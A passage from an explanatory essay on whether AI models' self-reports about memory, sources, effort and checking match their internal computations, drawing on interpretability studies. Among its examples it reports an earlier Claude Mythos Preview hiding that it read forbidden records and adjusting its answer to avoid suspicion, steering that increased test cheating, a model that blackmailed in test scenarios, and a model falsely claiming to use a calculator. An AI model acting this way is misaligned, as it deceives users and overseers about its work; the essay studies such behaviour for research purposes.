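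The published analysis doesn't settle this because it traces the answer 48, not the word "possessed". The "say 48" feature helped cause the errors in the text, so it almost certainly influenced the description indirectly, through those errors. The description meets Lindsey's internality criterion only if the override also influenced it through a path inside the network.

The order of events suggests that the text was important. At the first 48, the model added a tick and wrote "Hmm, interesting, I'm getting 48". If it had been able to detect the override directly, it could have mentioned it then. It complained only after more 48s had accumulated. This is weak evidence, since the transcript has cuts and a model may not report all the information it has.

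The model's later comments don't help much either. In an interview before its release, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as its computation "being overridden by something external to its reasoning", and suggested that this could be a bad experience if it had experiences. The description fits the evidence, but the model gave it in a separate conversation, without access to the activations from the triangle problem, and Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed.

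### Disowning a word that someone else inserted

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment on a similar question, in which the text stays the same while the internal state changes. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted a random word as its reply, a technique called prefilling. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

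By rereading the sentence, a model could judge that "bread" was an unlikely response and infer that it had been inserted. It could also compare the word with the output its earlier activations made likely. To distinguish between these methods, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations at tokens before the inserted word. The visible conversation was unchanged, but the model now tended to accept "bread" as its own choice.

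He repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model called its reply an accident. Injecting the matching concept reduced that rate more than injecting a random one. The matching concept had no similar effect when he injected it after the inserted word, while the model was reading the follow-up question. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten what it had read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

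A model's judgement that "I didn't mean to say that" can therefore depend on its earlier activations and not only on the text. The reasons it gives are less reliable. After accepting an inserted word, Opus 4.1 made up a reason the word had come to mind. In one example the reason was plausible and confidently stated, but in the "bread" example it was so strange that the model backed away from it.

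This result casts some doubt on the idea that Opus 4.6 detected the override in the triangle problem. A representation of 48 was present before the model wrote its answer, much as the injected "bread" was present before the inserted word. By analogy, the model should have accepted 48 as its own answer, but it repeatedly disowned it.

Several things could explain the difference. The model had also worked out 24, so its activations may have supported two answers. The "say 48" feature may lie in a part of the network that the ownership check doesn't use. That would fit Lindsey's experiment, where injecting concepts worked best slightly over halfway through the network and failed at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts. Opus 4.6 may also differ from Opus 4.1. Or the model may have disowned 48 because it contradicted the written derivation, in which case the description would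 be a sensible reading of the transcript.

### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher with access to the model could separate these explanations by varying the text and the state independently.

| | The text already contains repeated 48s | The text contains no 48 yet |
|---|---|---|
| **"Say 48" is active** | The original transcript, cut just before the demon | The same problem, stopped before the first answer |
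| **"Say 48" is suppressed** | The same transcript, with the feature suppressed at every token | The same problem, stopped at the same place, with the feature suppressed |

The researcher would first need to show that the suppression works. If they apply it from the problem statement onwards in a fresh attempt, the model should write 24 and box 24. That result would also confirm the causal link that the attribution graph only estimates. If 48 keeps appearing, the memorised answer has another route to the output, and the other comparisons would mean little.

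The main comparison is between the two cells on the left. Their text is identical, so any difference in what the model writes next must come from the activations. The researcher would measure how likely the model is to write that something other than its own processing produced the answer, whether or not it uses the word "possessed".

If suppressing the feature barely changes the odds, the description probably came from the text. If the odds fall, the description depends on the override and is grounded in it. The odds could also rise. With nothing in the activations to support 48, the model might be even more likely to treat the 48s in the text as foreign, as it did with the inserted "bread". The description would then depend on the model's internal state, but in the wrong direction, because it would reflect a mismatch between the text and the activations and be more likely without the override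 than with it.

The cells on the right test whether the model can detect the pull before there is an error to read. In both cells, the researcher would ask the model whether anything apart from its working is affecting its answer. More "yes" answers with the feature active would be strong evidence of internal access, provided that "yes" answers to unrelated questions don't show the same increase.

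Two controls from concept injection also apply. Suppressing an unrelated feature by the same amount should have no effect. If suppressing the original feature also makes the model less likely to write "possessed" in a story about somebody else, the suppression may be acting on the word rather than the self-description.

One transcript would not be enough, because the demon metaphor may have fit by luck. Anthropic has at least the 40 examples from Mythos Preview that it used for the emotion readings. Outsiders could reward an open model for wrong answers to a few dozen problems and see whether it starts to thrash.

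### When the interference really does come from outside

Claude Mythos 5 is a useful comparison because Anthropic deliberately interfered with it. To stop people from using the model to develop competing AI systems, Anthropic first built safeguards that altered the model's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes of these safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress, which Anthropic describes as "qualitatively similar" to answer thrashing. The safeguards it launched did not increase apparent distress, and it later replaced them with a version that passes requests for this kind of work to a less capable model.

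If Mythos 5 had written during one of those failures that something outside it was interfering, it would have been right in a sense that Opus 4.6 was not. Anthropic has not published what Mythos 5 wrote about itself in those episodes. Comparing that text with what models write during ordinary thrashing would show whether they describe an intervention by their developer differently from a memorised answer. If they used the same words for both, a developer who read "possessed" in a transcript would know to investigate, but would still have to find the cause by other means.

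## Memory: when a model says it remembered or read an answer

The 48 in the triangle problem was a memory in one sense, since training had stored it in the weights. A user who reads "I remember" in a chat usually thinks of other sources, for example an earlier message or a conversation from last week. A deployed model can draw on all of these, and each needs a different test.

| What "I remember" refers to | Where the information is | How to test the claim |
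|---|---|---|
| A fact from training | The weights | Ask for it in an empty conversation, with no documents or notes |
| Something earlier in the conversation | The current context | Find it in the transcript, then change it and see whether the answer changes |
| Something from a previous session | A file or database outside the network | Check whether the software put the note into the prompt, then run the prompt again without it |

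Claims about the weights are the hardest to check, because there is no record to look up. If a model answers correctly in an empty conversation, its weights must contain the fact or enough to work it out. But that doesn't show the model relied on its weights on another occasion, when the prompt included a document containing the answer.

The network doesn't change between sessions, so a model that remembers last week is relying on software around it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes several such systems, including Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, and MemGPT, which lets the model manage its own store. The software normally puts the stored notes in the prompt as text. "I remember that you're vegetarian" therefore implies that a note exists, the software retrieved it, and it affected the answer. *Know It, Act on It* points out that evaluations of these systems have tested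 whether a model can recover the information, but not whether the information affects what the model does.

The note itself may also be wrong. A user might write "I think the deadline might be the 12th" and the software might save "Deadline: the 12th". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) finds that when compression removes the source and the doubt like this, models repeat the value confidently. In all five models tested, a single wrong note carried through every later step. The researchers consider such a note worse than an empty memory, since a model with no note might have admitted that it didn't know. A checker should therefore compare the model's claim with the original conversation as well as the note.

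### Where an answer came from

When a model answers a question about a document, both the document and the model's weights may contain the answer. A source report is the model's statement about which of them the answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models produce these reports.

Researchers gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, simple questions, each with a one-sentence document. Asked for the capital of France and given the document "The capital of France is Paris", a model answered "Paris" and, when asked for the source, replied "context". When the document was "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", it still answered "Paris" but gave the source as "knowledge". The models had instructions to prefer a relevant document to their own knowledge, so when the document named Tokyo as the capital of France, they answered "Tokyo"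 and gave the source as "context".

The researchers considered three ways a model might produce the report:

- It re-reads the document when asked, and checks whether the answer is there.
- It judges the answer against its own knowledge, so that "Tokyo" must have come from the document.
- It reads a trace that the earlier computation left in its activations.

The unedited runs already suggest that judging the answer isn't the whole explanation, because "Paris" fits the model's knowledge equally well in both cases and the reports still differ. To separate the other two explanations, the researchers edited the key-value cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. For every token and layer, this cache stores a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which carries the information they receive. The edits changed this stored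 state without changing the visible question and answer.

The researchers first removed the document's entries from the cache, or replaced them with another document's. If the models were re-reading the document, their reports should have changed, but none did in any of the four models. The models could quote the replacement document, so the edit had taken effect.

They then took pairs of runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cache for the question and answer from one run into the other. Every report now matched the run the cache came from, in both directions and in all four models. A model whose context contained only a sentence about Canada reported that "Paris" came from the document. Copying from a run with the same type of document changed nothing. Neither re-reading nor judging the answer can explain these results, because the document and the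 answer were the same before and after the copy.

### How little of the cache carries the report

To find the part of the cache responsible, Afendulev and colleagues averaged the difference between values from runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. They then steered with the result, separately at each layer and for the question and the answer:

d = average of (V_supporting − V_irrelevant)

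In the two smaller models, they fitted the direction d on some kinds of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested it on others, such as painters and inventors. Adding or subtracting three times d reversed at least 98.9% of the models' reports with every type of document, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

Steering shows that a direction can change the report, but not that the model normally relies on it. For that, the researchers copied the whole cache across again and restored only the component along the fitted direction. If v_D is the copied value, v_R the original one and u the fitted direction scaled to length 1, the restored value is:

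v = v_D − ⟨v_D, u⟩u + ⟨v_R, u⟩u

The angle brackets denote how far a vector extends along u. After a similar correction to the keys, the copied cache changed only 1.1% of reports in one model and none in the other, compared with 100% before. Copying the fitted components alone changed 97.9% of reports in the first model and 100% in the second. Restoring other directions that accounted for a similar amount of the difference had little or no effect, so the result doesn't just reflect how much of the cache the researchers restored.

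The same direction also affected the answers. When the researchers steered the two models towards memory while they were answering, the models gave the remembered answer in 71% and 51% of cases, despite instructions to use the document. Steering towards the document overrode instructions to answer from memory in 85% and 73% of cases. Random directions had little effect except in one condition, where they switched 24% of answers.

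### What the source report is a report of

This is much stronger evidence of grounding than the demon transcript. The reports change with the state even though the text is identical, so they meet Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality. The main results also held for Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97% to 100% of reports followed the copied cache.

The accuracy of source reports is a separate matter. The researchers wanted to know what would change the expected report, so they kept only the runs in which the model had given it, which were most of the runs. The expected report may also be false. When the document says that the capital of France is Paris, a model can take "Paris" from its weights without using the document. The trace might record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both.

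The timing of the trace fits availability slightly better than use. In three of the four models, copying the cache for the question alone changed 75% to 100% of reports, while copying the cache for the answer alone changed at most 3%, so most of the trace was in place before the model had written anything. The trace could still reflect use, because the network may select a source while processing the end of the question. The researchers also kept the document fixed and used instructions to vary whether the model relied on it. A direction fitted to that contrast changed reports too, but the answers had also changed, so the direction did not isolate use.

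A user who reads "I got this from the contract you uploaded" will assume that a different contract would have produced a different answer. Evidence only that the contract's text was available to the model wouldn't support that assumption. The direct test is to change the relevant clause before the model answers and see whether the answer changes.

Everything else in the prompt should stay the same during that test. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Rewording only the question could change how often a model gave the remembered answer by 80 percentage points or more. Inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells raised one model's use of the false statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered it in several others. A model that uses a document under one wording may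 therefore ignore it under another.

### Comparing the network with and without the document

Changing the document creates a conflict that may not have existed originally. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) look for a signal that works when the document and the weights agree. They call their method computational reality monitoring, after psychologists' term for distinguishing what a person perceived from what they imagined.

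The method runs a model with and without a passage in its context and compares the activations at the last token:

shift = ⟨h_with − h_without, v⟩

Here v is the direction along which these differences vary most at a given layer. A classifier takes the shifts from several layers and predicts whether the passage was in the model's training data. If it was, the model could have reproduced the content from memory.

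Across nine models, the classifier scored 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that used only the probability of the text scored 0.55 to 0.60. When the labels were shuffled, the classifier's score fell to 0.5, as expected. Adding noise to the layers with the strongest signal weakened the signal, though adding it to the earliest layers often weakened the signal more.

The labels are a weakness of the study. Yu and colleagues counted Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as training data and passages from after February 2018 as new, but the models date from 2024, so some had probably trained on the newer passages too. The classifier may also partly detect the age of the subject matter. Matching the topics changed the scores by at most 0.06, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

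The method did no better than guessing on another benchmark, MIMIR. The researchers attribute this to MIMIR's two groups coming from different sources. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the method's score of 0.84 to 0.97 on a set of books, where they say the groups also differ by domain.

Yu and colleagues state that the classifier detects only average differences between groups and can't establish which source a model used for any one answer, which is what a user wants to know. Perfect labels wouldn't remove this limit. A model may read a passage that it could have recalled, or recall something similar when it reads a new one. Finding no difference also wouldn't show that a model relies on its documents, since it might use memory in a way the method doesn't detect.

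They conclude that the next step is to test such methods on answers whose source is known. The dataset in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such answers. Each example makes only the context or only stored knowledge available, which forces the model to answer from that source. A probe that works on these examples might still fail in the hard case, where both sources are available.

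### Who said it first

"As you mentioned earlier" is also a source report, but about the conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether six open models could tell their own words from a user's. Each model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up, and later judged whether the word had come from outside or from itself.

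When the question followed immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. With supplied words, Llama 3.3 70B was right in at least 94% of cases, but Gemma 3 12B fell to 48% in one condition. Miscopying was the best predictor of these errors. A model that had written a different word in place of the supplied one often claimed that word as its own, which is arguably correct.

In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any source questions. Without feedback, they were right about 76% of supplied words but only 38% of their own. The higher figure is misleading, because a model that attributes every word to the user will be right about all the supplied ones. A standard measure from psychology corrects for this:

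d′ = z(own words called own) − z(supplied words called own)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A model that can't tell the two sources apart scores 0, whatever its bias. Most models scored close to 0, but Llama 3.3 scored about 2. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations.

Telling the models whether each answer was right brought both average accuracies to about 57%, but individual models reacted very differently. With 10 pairs, Gemma 3 12B began to reverse its answers, and its d′ fell to −0.95. Llama 3.3 became slightly better at telling the sources apart, but was now more confident when wrong than when right. Feedback also increased miscopying. Over the whole experiment, a model's confidence in a source judgement did not predict whether the judgement was correct.

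Ranjan and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the cause of these failures is unknown. They left the maximum context length at their software's default setting. Anyone repeating the study should check that the full conversation reached the model, because losing the early turns would produce similar errors. Delay also limits how far the cache experiments apply, since Afendulev and colleagues always asked for the source right after the answer. A developer can check a claim like "as you mentioned" without relying on the model, because the transcript records who wrote what.

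### Names that seem familiar

No transcript can confirm that a model remembers a fact from training. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline factual questions. Features that promote declining are active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress the default features and the model answers.

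The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal. The model then gives a plausible answer that looks just like one it remembered.

Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar directions in Gemma 2. Steering with them made the model invent facts about unknown people and refuse questions about known ones. The "unknown" directions also weakened the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. The researchers describe these directions as a form of self-knowledge, which seems fair if it means that the model represents whether it recognises a name.

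A model can retrieve wrong information. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that in Arabic the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that the same steering mechanism still works on this wrong answer.

A model's "I don't know" may be no better grounded than its "I remember". Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model refused to answer 147, all about events after its training data ended. It never refused an obscure question about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of those wrong. Its refusals seem to have depended more on cues such as a recent year than on whether it had the answer.

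Kazei could use steering to make the model begin with the words of a refusal in most cases where it had answered wrongly, but only about a third of these replies continued as real refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations worked equally well. Steering the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers and left the correct answers unchanged. The steering direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins, with little effect on the knowledge behind it.

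A checker can split "I remember that she wrote that paper" into three claims: the model recognised her name, it retrieved a stored link between her and the paper, and that link is correct. A known-name feature supports only the first claim. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers. These may be more useful for checking whether the link is correct.

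### Recalling a solution and working one out

A model can also misjudge whether it recalled a solution or reasoned its way to one. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue that memorised solutions lead models to overestimate their ability. They asked four models to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were sure they could solve. They then swapped technical terms, translated the instructions and changed the numbers by about 15%. The same models had to solve each altered problem or mark it as one they could not solve.

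Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46% of the altered problems, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 79%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the original confidence came from memorised solutions. The figures show that these models' judgements of their own ability were unstable, but they are weaker evidence of memorisation, because nobody checked whether the original problems were in the training data. The changes may also have damaged some problems, since altering one number by 15% can make it inconsistent with the others, and the researchers inspected only 10% of the samples by hand.

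Anthropic used a better design to test Claude Mythos Preview on a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Most of the question-and-answer pairs had appeared in the model's training data. Anthropic altered 100 items so that the right answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model reciting stored answers should have done worse on the altered items, but Mythos Preview did better. Finding an answer in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a model recalled it.

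A model can also use both recall and reasoning in the same answer. On one problem in a benchmark built from real software repairs, Mythos Preview derived a solution, built it and tested it. According to Anthropic, it then seemed to "recall" the reference patch, and the patch it produced contained the reference's exact helper functions. The model would have been right to report that it had worked out a fix, but probably wrong to report that this was the fix it submitted.

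The evidence for recall here is the match between the two patches. A researcher could also check whether the model's activations represented the reference's function names while it was still reading the problem. If they did, the derivation may have depended on the stored patch from the start. If the names appeared only after the tests, the derivation was more likely to have been independent. Suppressing these representations would then show whether the model could reach a working fix without them.

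A false account of a source can also be deliberate. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was instructed not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted the answer without disclosing its source, and widened the confidence interval to make it look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, and the activation verbalizer's output referred to having seen the answer. The model evidently had access to the true source, so better introspection would not have made its account more honest. Anthropic has not observed this kind of cover-up in the final version.

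## Effort: when a model says it worked, checked or struggled

After a long task, a model may write that it struggled with the problem, thought hard about it or checked the result twice. When people talk about effort, they can mean how much work they did, how hard the task seemed or how much strain they felt. These usually go together in people but may not in a language model, so a checker has to decide which one a sentence is about.

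### What a model can do more of

A standard transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. A common estimate is two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion operations whether it is writing "the" or the last digit of a difficult sum. It can't put more work into a more important token, so it can do more work overall only by writing more tokens, calling more tools or making more attempts, and readers can count all of these in a log.

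The amount of computation per token can vary. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so later tokens need somewhat more, however easy they are. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, though usually the same number each time. A few experimental designs skip layers on easy tokens or repeat layers on hard ones, and a model built that way could truthfully say it worked harder on a single word.

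A model can also use the same amount of computation differently. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers, but the J-lens readings in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* included "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done". So "I concentrated on it" could be a true claim about what the activations represented, and "I'm halfway through" might also describe something real, but neither implies that the network did more computation.

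### Carrying the one

The best-known mismatch between a model's account of its work and the work itself involves adding 36 and 59. Anthropic used an attribution graph to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum, in the same 2025 research that traced how familiar names suppress refusals.

The graph contained two parallel paths. On one, features for the approximate size of the two numbers led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". Together, these determine the answer, 95. The estimate can be rough because any value between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

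When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same set of features.

The first step in the model's account is partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9. The second is wrong because the graph shows no carry from the ones to the tens. The tens digit comes from the rough estimate instead. The third is also wrong, because the network never added 3, 5 and 1.

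This mismatch is unusually clear because the model named specific steps and the graph accounts for both digits without them. An intervention supports the last-digit path. The same 6-plus-9 feature helps Haiku predict a year ending in 5 in a journal citation, and replacing it with a 9-plus-9 feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Attribution graphs can miss steps, so a weak carry signal remains possible, although it isn't needed to produce the answer.

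Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its explanations imitate those in its training data, most of which presumably describe the method taught in schools, while it adds using whatever method training reinforced.

The case covers one-word answers to two-digit sums in a small model from 2024. It doesn't show that models always misdescribe their reasoning, or that they never carry. In the same research, Haiku wrote out its reasoning for another problem, which required the square root of 0.64, and the graph confirmed that it had worked from the square root of 64. If a model writes "carry the 1" before it answers, later tokens can use that carry.

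### Carrying in other models

Later research on other models also finds parallel computations. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each circle is ambiguous alone, since 85 and 95 have the same position on the circle with a period of 10, but together they determine the answer. Llama uses the same base-10 mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August, so if it claimed to have counted through the months, it would probably be wrong.

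Some models represent carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the sum of a column's own digits and the carry into that column both become readable at layer 24. This suggests that the model works them out together, unlike the school method, which finishes one column before starting the next. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit carry in a small transformer trained on multiplication, and suggests that large pretrained models may lack one because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

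*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested whether Olmo-3-7B-Instruct uses the carries that probes can read from its activations. Dalton took pairs of problems that differed in one carry and copied activations from one problem into the other. If the copied activations controlled the carry, exactly one digit of the answer should have changed. Direct copying produced the expected answer in none of the 64 pairs. A method that learns which part of the activation to copy succeeded in 12.5% of pairs. The model may spread the carry across many activations, or the interventions may have missed it.

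Carries that the model had written down mattered more. Dalton found that blocking attention to the sentence where the model applied a carry had about as much effect as blocking a random sentence. Blocking both that sentence and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the relevant digit significantly more than blocking a random pair of sentences. It also disrupted other digits, so the carry may not explain the whole effect.

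When a model has written out its calculation, "I carried the 1" may therefore describe something it relied on. After a one-word answer, the same claim is about a hidden process, which Haiku described incorrectly. These later studies examine how models add, so a full replication would also require asking each model how it got its answer.

### Hard for people and hard for the model

"This was a hard problem" might mean that people find it hard, that this model often gets it wrong, or that the answer took a long time to write. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict difficulty from the activations just before the answer. The best correlation between predicted and rated difficulty was 0.88 for competition maths problems rated by how well people did on them, and 0.58 for school maths problems rated by how well language models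 did. The difference in problems may account for some of the gap.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared both kinds of difficulty on the same competition problems. Human difficulty came from students' results, and model difficulty from the model's own success rate over K attempts:

s = (number of correct answers) / K

The probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for humans, but at only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes more tokens before answering at higher effort settings, the correlation with success fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Some of the fall may be statistical, because K was only 5 for this model and success rates vary less once a model solves most of the problems.

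The wording of a problem also reveals much of its difficulty. A baseline using only word frequencies predicted human difficulty with correlations of 0.72 to 0.74, so the activations added at most 0.15. If a model correctly calls a problem hard for people, it may just be recognising the kind of problem. A model's success rate is harder to predict from the wording, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.47, so a model predicting its own success well would be better evidence that it has access to its own state.

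GPT-OSS reasoned at greater length on problems that are harder for humans, even when it reliably solved them. It can therefore write thousands of tokens about a problem it almost never gets wrong. "I worked hard on this" would be true of the number of tokens, but it would mislead a user who took it as a warning that the answer might be wrong.

Lugoloobi and Russell note that models do badly when asked to estimate how hard a problem is, and *Learning More from Less* (2026) reports that difficulty estimates based on a model's activations or attention patterns are often more reliable than the model's explicit judgement. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) uses difficulty estimates from a model's activations to adjust how the model samples and revises its answers.

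*Structured but Silent* (2026) directly compares a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own answers on a related task, classifying 920 queries by the capabilities they require on three scales. The probe got all three scales right for 94% of queries. The model, when given four examples and asked directly, did so for 68%. The probe alone was right on 30% of queries, and the model alone on 4%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned the labelling scheme in training while the model had to infer it from the examples.

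### Why a readable signal may not affect the words

A probe may detect a problem's difficulty from the activations even if the model's statements about difficulty don't depend on that information. The model might call a problem tricky because people usually call such problems tricky, or because the user did.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave seven models maths problems, many of them made unsolvable by removing information or adding a contradiction. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's reasoning treated it as solvable. The two probes' directions were related but distinct, with cosine similarities between 0.26 and 0.65, where 1 would mean the same direction.

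The researchers then added a hint that the problem might be unsolvable. With one such prompt, the second probe's output changed while the first's stayed the same in 55% of cases for Gemma 4 31B, and the reverse happened in 8%. The other models showed the same pattern, though in one case the difference was not statistically significant. The hint mostly changed what the model was going to write about the problem, and had much less effect on the information about whether it was solvable.

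Steering could show whether the words depend on the signal. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy", which made its answers shorter and more accurate, partly because it no longer repeated itself until it ran out of space. They measured accuracy and length, so it is unclear whether the model would also have called the problems easier.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies that predict a model's success from its activations don't control for problem difficulty. A probe labelled "struggling" might therefore detect only that the problem is hard. Comparing several attempts at the same problem would separate the effect of difficulty from that of struggle.

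### Vectors for strain

Words such as "stuck" and "desperate" imply more than difficulty. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains how researchers built the vectors used to test such words. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, ran the stories back through the model, and recorded the activations characteristic of that emotion.

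In one check, a user told the model that they had taken some Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading just before the reply rose and the "calm" reading fell. The wording was otherwise identical, so the vectors weren't just responding to emotional language.

The researchers then used steering to test whether the vectors affect behaviour. They gave the model coding tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. Adding the "desperate" vector made cheating more common, and adding "calm" made it less common. The vectors had similar effects on blackmail in an early version of the model, which blackmailed someone in 22% of test scenarios without steering.

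The model's text didn't reliably show these changes. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated more and filled its text with outbursts in capitals. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but some of the text read as composed and methodical. So a checker can't use calm prose to rule out such a state.

The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is writing or about to write, rather than a lasting mood. Checking a claim such as "I've been frustrated throughout" therefore requires readings from the whole task.

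### Two tasks the model could not finish

The Claude Mythos Preview system card follows these vectors through two long failures. In one, the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality. In the other, it needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output.

| Stage | What the model wrote or did | Vector readings |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality: first attempts | Noticed that the problem was underspecified, then tried to prove it anyway | "Desperate" rose steadily |
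| Inequality: "giving up" | Wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck", claimed to give up, kept trying | "Desperate" stayed high |
| Inequality: workaround | Set the free variables to zero and reworked this approach 56 times | "Desperate" fell, then spiked when the model doubted the approach |
| Inequality: final answer | Confidently presented an incorrect proof | "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose |
| Broken tool: first dozen commands | Tried commands that failed silently | "Frustrated" peaked |
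| Broken tool: rest of the 847 attempts | Tried filenames, network ports and DNS queries to get the output; wrote "# This is getting desperate" in its code | "Desperate" built gradually, then fluctuated |
| Broken tool: end | Drafted and redrafted an apology | "Sorry" rose |

In the first transcript, the model was right to say "I'm stuck", because the inequality couldn't be proved as stated. Its claim to be giving up was wrong, as the transcript alone shows. The "desperate" reading stayed high when it said this, so the reading matched the model's behaviour better than its words did. But when the reading fell, the model still had dozens of attempts to make, so a lower reading didn't mean the work was over.

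The comment "This is getting desperate" matches the reading in the second transcript, but this is weak evidence of grounding. The vector responds to the concept of desperation, so the comment itself may have raised the reading. The model also wrote "Desperate hack", a phrase programmers use for ugly workarounds and a fair description of smuggling output through DNS queries. Anyone who read hundreds of failed commands might also have chosen the word "desperate".

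The published curves can't show which came first because Anthropic averaged the readings over 500 tokens in the first transcript and 2,000 in the second, and both spans are much longer than any of the comments. Unsmoothed readings from just before the first mention of desperation would be more informative.

A better test would be to rerun the broken-tool task with the "desperate" vector suppressed, to see whether the model stops sooner and whether its comments change. The published steering results come from Sonnet 4.5, so they make it plausible that this state drove Mythos Preview's behaviour but don't show that it did. Peiris's alternative, that the vector tracks a situation such as running out of options, also fits both transcripts. Whichever explanation is right, the readings have practical value because signs of distress sometimes helped Anthropic find faults in its training tasks, as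 with answer thrashing.

Some claims about effort can be tested from behaviour alone. Eleos found that Mythos Preview tends to say it prefers complex tasks, but doesn't choose them over simple ones.

### Claims of having checked

"I ran the tests and they all passed" is easier to verify than a claim about strain, because the software around the model can record every tool call. The checker should use that record and ignore any output the model typed into its own reply, since the model could have made it up. Four questions cover most cases:

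1. Did the model call the tool?
2. Did it do so after its last change to the work?
3. Did the output match what the model reported?
4. Would the check have failed if the work had been wrong?

Anthropic documented a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. A longer calculation required the cosine of 23,423. The attribution graph showed no sign that the model had computed the cosine, which suggests that it guessed, although the graph could have missed something.

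In a second version, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model's next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, and the graph showed that the model worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's calculation changed to match. A user who wanted an independent check would have received their own answer with a plausible calculation to support it.

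A log also can't show that the model used a result. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 after a rigged tool had returned 492, the log would have shown that it ran the code. Comparing the two numbers reveals that the model didn't report the tool's result. But if the tool had also returned 491, a reader couldn't have told from the log that the model was relying mainly on its earlier calculation.

Many checks happen in the model's written reasoning, without a tool. In one example from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Nemotron3-Nano rechecks a step in a trigonometry problem. Altering the text of that check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

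Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this pattern in nine models. After each step of reasoning, they estimated from the activations whether the model already favoured the correct answer, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed on 62% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58% were steps that continued the reasoning while the model's answer barely changed.

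The answer never changed during such steps in the 314 cases the researchers examined. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had defined these steps by how little the answer's probability moved. In a second, more independent test, replacing the text of these steps with other text changed the accuracy of the final answers by 0.2 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no change.

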